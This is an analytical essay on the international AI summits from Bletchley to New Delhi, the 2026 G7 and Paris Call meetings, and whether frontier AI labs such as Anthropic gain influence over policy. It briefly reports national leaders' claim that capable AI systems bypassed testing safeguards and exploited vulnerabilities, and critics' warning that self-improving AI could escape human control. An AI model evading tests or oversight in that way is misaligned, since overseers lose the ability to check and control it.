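On one view, the series exists because of Bletchley, and therefore because of whatever caused Bletchley. This is true of the Seoul summit, because without a first summit South Korea would have had no declaration to check progress on, no British co-host and no reason to choose May 2024.

France and India inherited something less definite. They took over an event that presidents and chief executives already expected to attend, with an expert report timed to appear just before it. India's summit drew delegations from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state or government. A new conference would probably have struggled to do that at its first attempt. The British commitment also outlasted Sunak. He said on the podcast that the Labour government had kept some of the team that organised Bletchley, which preserved their contacts in other capitals.

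The rival view is that the hosts had their own reasons and would have built something similar anyway. Macron is the best evidence for it. In 2026 he brought the heads of the three labs to a G7 summit in June and convened another meeting on AI safety in November, and neither was part of the series. He evidently did not need Britain's format to bring AI executives and heads of government together. This is a slightly imperfect test, because he had already hosted one of the summits by 2026 and knew the people.

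The summits' change of focus from safety to action to impact partly supports both views. The summits grew after the hosts stopped emphasising extreme risk, from about 150 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris. This suggests that fear of extreme risk was not what held the series together, and the warnings that helped bring about the first summit cannot explain why so many people went to the third.

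Macron and Modi each took over the existing summit and gave it a new purpose, when they could have held an investment conference or a technology fair and let the safety summits lapse. This suggests that a place in the series was worth having. The hosts had their own reasons for holding the later summits, but much of the audience came from Bletchley.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there is a 60 per cent chance that Bletchley depended on some kind of advocacy by AI developers. The chance that a later summit also depended on it is then 60 per cent multiplied by the chance that the later summit depended on Bletchley.

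| Summit | Chance that it needed Bletchley | Chance that it needed developer advocacy in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 95% | 57% |
| Paris | 50% | 30% |
| New Delhi | 40% | 24% |

The figures in the last column cannot exceed 60 per cent, the chance that Bletchley depended on the developers, because each multiplies that chance by the chance that the later summit depended on Bletchley. They are lower where the host had its own reasons to hold a summit. The calculation assumes that the developers affected later summits only through Bletchley. If the head of a lab had personally persuaded Macron to host, the figure for Paris would be too low. The calculation also treats the two chances as independent, but if Sunak would have ignored AI without the labs' warnings, Macron might have ignored it too. Such a link would raise the figures, but not above the chance that each summit depended on Bletchley.

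Of the three figures, I am most confident in the one for Seoul. The figure for Paris is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as the same event. France would probably have held some large meeting on AI by 2025, given how much Macron wanted investment. A meeting that included most of the world's governments is less certain, and I would put the odds close to even.

### Sunak on the change of theme

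Sunak told Smith he was "relatively relaxed" about later hosts changing the subject, and thought it was good that leaders had a yearly chance to discuss AI with each other and with the companies. He praised the New Delhi summit for covering what AI could do for health care, education and farming in poorer countries. He was less happy about the Paris summit, which "felt like a slight change away from the agenda" set at Bletchley.

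He blamed this mainly on the new American administration, which he thought treated any concern with safety as a threat to growth. He also blamed people who had used the safety agenda to bring in social questions, because these divide politicians along party lines in a way that national security often does not. Smith pointed out that neither the United States nor Britain, which had started the series, signed the Paris declaration. The British government complained at the time that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

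Sunak's explanation fits the American refusal better than it fits the change of theme. President Trump took office only three weeks before the Paris summit, much too late for Macron to redesign it around him. The simpler explanation is that Macron wanted the summit to focus on adoption and investment, and as host he could set the theme.

In the May 2026 interview, Sunak said that "the pendulum has swung back" towards safety. His reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company had limited its release. When Smith asked whether it was time to return to what they had discussed at Bletchley, Sunak agreed. Sunak advises Anthropic, and he joked about his bias when he praised its handling of the model. He also founded the summit series, so he has a reason to call its survival a success.

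### The three labs at the G7

On 17 June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei spoke to the G7 leaders over a working lunch at Evian-les-Bains, in the French Alps. Three years after their private meeting with one prime minister, they were addressing seven governments, and journalists soon learned much of what they had said.

All three warned that governments had very little time. Amodei thought AI would be better than people at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis thought it would take three to five. They focused on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as the Bletchley agenda had. Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced systems, and Altman made a similar plea, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV (2026). "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told the leaders.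 More than a dozen AI bosses were present, according to Newsday (2026).

SecurityWeek reported that Altman asked for an "international forum" to set globally accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Governments and companies had already met at four AI summits by then, so he presumably wanted a standing body with technical staff rather than an annual conference with a new host and theme each time. His request was closer to the agency OpenAI had proposed in 2023 than to any of the summits.

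The three men disagreed about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to control access to the technology. Altman objected that, once safeguards were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". Hassabis proposed an international standards body that the United States would lead and the main labs would support. A month later, each had published a plan, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). All three plans included independent testing and an American-led body but differed on the US government's role.

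Macron and the labs shared the lead at Evian. Macron hosted the summit and had his own aims, among them keeping advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. The labs supplied the urgency. Keir Starmer, representing Britain, described their influence directly when he told the room, "If AI leaders are worried about this, politicians are worried." The leaders also had a worry that did not come from the labs. Less than a week earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off access to its most advanced model, which reminded the other governments how much they depended on Washington for AI.

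### The calls of autumn 2026

Governments took the lead on 21 September, when the Finnish presidency published a joint appeal from national leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they came from 21 countries, the European Commission also took part, and they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Because they could cite things that had already happened, they had less need of others' warnings than Sunak, Biden and Guterres in 2023, who had mostly cited what developers and scientists feared might happen.

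Macron convened the next meeting himself. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days beforehand that he had invited researchers and people from the industry to the Élysée Palace for 9 November. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that about 50 people joined the discussions, including Altman, Amodei and Smith by video. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, known as the Paris Call. Neither did China, Meta or Google, which owns Hassabis's lab.

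The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first signatories. The list was open to additions. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, as Sakana AI was no longer included.

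A government led here too, although the companies may have influenced the wording. Developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Company lawyers would ask for qualifications like these, but cautious diplomats also use them.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also drew on some of what Bletchley started, without naming it. The signatories say they were building on the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, the Evian meeting, a UN Security Council session on 23 September and the leaders' call of that week. They also leave out Macron's own summit of 2025. But the Seoul commitments came from the series that began at Bletchley, and the signatories wanted to use an international network of government testing bodies, the kind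 of institution that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley.

Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), a report from Libnanews, a small Lebanese outlet. If that is right, the country that started the summits did not intend to rely on the Geneva summit alone.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In this case the lead came from the UN, whose work on AI governance began before the summits.

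The developers soon took a leading role again, but as in 2023, the order of events does not settle who persuaded whom. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Leaders of 21 countries had been calling for mandatory testing since September, but the heads of the same labs had asked the G7 for international rules in June.

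## Does the episode show that building frontier AI earns a say in policy?

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI work at the companies building it, partly because they believe governments listen to those at the frontier. The spring of 2023 looks like a good example. Amodei had left OpenAI to found a lab that would take safety more seriously, and two years later he discussed existential threats with the prime minister in the Cabinet Room, with a summit following in November.

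### The case for building what you fear

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in its 2018 charter, when Amodei worked there. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the final stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building the technology first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it.

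Anthropic gave a different main reason in March 2023. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because large models differ in kind from small ones. Influence on governments was mostly a contingency plan. If safe AI proved nearly impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. The research argument for Anthropic could therefore hold even if the policy argument failed.

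Policy influence later became a more explicit part of the case for building frontier AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success gives Anthropic more impact on "policy issues and industry norms". Some critics accept that last point. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), for example, calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but lists policy influence among the arguments in its favour.

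The policy argument works only if frontier work gets a lab's leaders a hearing they would not otherwise have had, the hearing changes what governments do, and those changes reduce the danger from AI by more than the lab adds by joining the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that, if it behaved responsibly, the world would face less danger from AI than it would without the company. By that demanding standard, Anthropic must have made a difference of its own, beyond any influence AI companies had on Britain as a group.

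### Who got a hearing

When the UK government announced the summit, it described Sunak's guests as the heads of "the three most advanced frontier AI labs". They were evidently invited because of their models. Anthropic had released its first chatbot only ten weeks before Amodei came to Downing Street, and without it he would have been one of many worried researchers. Sunak's known meetings about AI with people outside government that spring were all with companies.

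The government also listened to people who were not building frontier AI. Hinton met the technology secretary and two other ministers in May. Hogarth wrote an essay, and the government put him in charge of its Taskforce two months later. The Center for AI Safety published the sentence that officials put first when they explained why Britain was holding a summit. But building frontier AI seems to have helped people get a meeting with the prime minister himself.

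That advantage may have been smaller than it looks. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, met Hinton on 10 May and joined Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives two weeks later. So at least one minister there had already had a chance to hear about the dangers from someone who no longer worked for an AI company. It is not known whether she passed on what Hinton told her.

### Knowing the technology and owning it

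The chief executives had information that ministers wanted. They knew what their next models might do and how much the last ones had surprised them. Anthropic's *Policy* web page describes this as "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. The executives also controlled the models, so they could decide whether officials got to test them.

Hinton had much of the lab leaders' expertise, and his meetings suggest that this was enough to get a minister's attention. But he had no control over their models, so he could not promise Sunak early access to GPT-5, and he may not have known what OpenAI planned to release next.

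Sunak wanted companies at the summit because they, not governments, were developing the technology. He would have needed them there even if they had dismissed the risks. Meta joined the testing session at Bletchley although nobody in its leadership had signed the extinction statement. A leading lab is invited whether or not its head is worried about the risks, so when worried people build one, they mainly change who attends.

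Control of the models can also weaken policy. The labs refused to hand over their model weights in 2023, and in 2026 a British minister rejected an AI law partly because it might mean losing access to the newest models. Anthropic says it has signed a formal agreement with Britain and built a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. A supplier has more opportunities than a campaigner to talk to officials, and officials have more reason to avoid upsetting it.

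Governments can learn some of what AI labs know without relying on their owners. Britain hired people from the labs to test models, and other employees resign and speak publicly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he quit over safety in September 2026. Both routes depend on people having worked at a frontier lab, but neither requires anyone to found another one.

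The chief executives' warnings also carried weight because they seemed to go against their commercial interests. But the more a lab uses its position to lobby, the less weight its warnings may carry. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that pursuing controversial policy goals hurts a lab that wants to be a neutral witness, because "people will discount what you say".

### Would two labs have been enough?

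Sunak remembered three competitors giving him the same warning. Altman and Hassabis could have given it without Amodei, since both had signed the extinction statement and their companies had already met Sunak that year. It is striking when two rivals agree that their own products are dangerous. A third rival makes the warning stronger, but probably by less than half.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a summit follows in 90 of 100 versions of 2023 when all three men come to Downing Street, in 85 when only Altman and Hassabis come, and in 50 when nobody does. The meeting was then needed for 40 of the 90 summits, but Amodei's presence was needed for only five. The labs could therefore have had a lot of influence together while the newest of them had very little.

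Amodei may have mattered more than that. In the Senate eight days earlier, Altman had avoided repeating his warning about extinction, and he might have found it harder to talk mainly about opportunities with Amodei beside him. When Clifford made the public case for the summit that autumn, he quoted Amodei. But no account of the meeting records what each man said. Anthropic was also reportedly slower than Google DeepMind to let the AI Safety Institute test its models before release.

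Amodei puts more emphasis on Anthropic's effect on other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. CA23 also says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. None of this depends on governments, so the summit is not evidence for or against it.

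### From a hearing to a safer technology

Even if the meeting led to the summit, Sunak decided how to respond to the warning, and he did not adopt the licences or international agency that OpenAI had proposed.

Anthropic's later experience in Washington is a reason to doubt that better models bring more influence over safety policy, since its models got Amodei access to the administration but not support for his aims. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company's relations with the White House were so strained that Amodei went to Washington to repair them. He met officials and senators from both parties, but the common ground his spokesperson mentioned was the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race". Ten months later, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026)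 reported that the company had warned investors that its views on safety might bring "political backlash" or "disproportionate regulatory action".

It is harder still to say whether the decisions of 2023 made AI safer. The AI Security Institute is the most likely to have helped, and Anthropic says it now submits its systems there for testing before release. However, the government had funded the institute's predecessor, the Taskforce, a month before the Downing Street meeting, so the lab leaders can take some credit for the testers' access to models but less for the existence of a British AI unit. The institute often kept its results private, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous flaws the companies fixed only because of its tests.

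### One success among unknown failures

The events of 2023 disprove the claim that politicians always ignore AI companies that talk about catastrophe, and the claim that they listen only to those companies. But a researcher deciding whether to join a lab cannot learn from one case how often such access is useful.

People discuss the Downing Street meeting because a summit followed it, and pay less attention to the White House meeting earlier that month, which did not lead to one. A single meeting, however well documented, is not enough to estimate how often labs succeed in influencing governments. That would require comparing attempts by labs and by outsiders, including those that failed.

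The timing was also unusual, because six months after ChatGPT came out, few politicians had settled views on AI and governments had hardly any staff of their own to test it. A safety-minded lab founded in 2026 would be trying to influence officials who have their own experts and have heard these warnings from chief executives for years.

### The price of a place at the frontier

Critics were already worried about the race when Anthropic released its first chatbot. One reader, commenting on *Core Views* on the Effective Altruism Forum, could see no effect of releasing Claude except "increasing arms race dynamics". Anthropic had acknowledged the danger in the essay, which said the company must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

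The company has since moved from catching up to leading. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a contributor to the same forum claimed that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. In early November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

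On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of racing "to build it first" while warning that self-improving AI could escape human control. They write that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, though the Center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the Center "joined" the coalition. Amodei had signed the Center's warning about extinction three years earlier.

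According to Constantin, the Center charged that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The last charge matters most for the policy argument, because a lab that uses its access to weaken laws may increase the risk it set out to reduce. Anthropic says it has supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The lobbying charge and Anthropic's statement could both be true, since a company can get a bill weakened and then endorse it.

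The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, so they cannot all have objected to Anthropic for the same reason. A few had business interests in AI, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another company. But Geoffrey Irving, who also signed, was chief scientist of the British AI Safety Institute when it was testing Anthropic's models, which makes him harder to dismiss as a rival or as someone who does not know the technology.

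Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charges one by one. Its closest reply came ten days later, when a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had defended the company's record in October, pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by China. These decisions presumably cost Anthropic money, which is some evidence that its concern is sincere, but they do not show whether it has slowed the race more than it has sped it up.

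Amodei acknowledges the problem in his November essay. He writes that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but that decision would rest with a company that has an interest in continuing.

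Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. On this view, warning governments is a duty the builders owe everyone else, not a benefit that justifies the building.

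Anthropic's defence also assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless, so one more lab adds little to the danger. But if other companies would have built the models anyway, their leaders might also have given the warnings. The argument works best for a lab that gives unusual warnings but builds ordinary models, which roughly describes Anthropic in May 2023. It fits less well now that Anthropic says it builds "the world's most capable AI systems" and the heads of its main rivals are also asking governments for limits.
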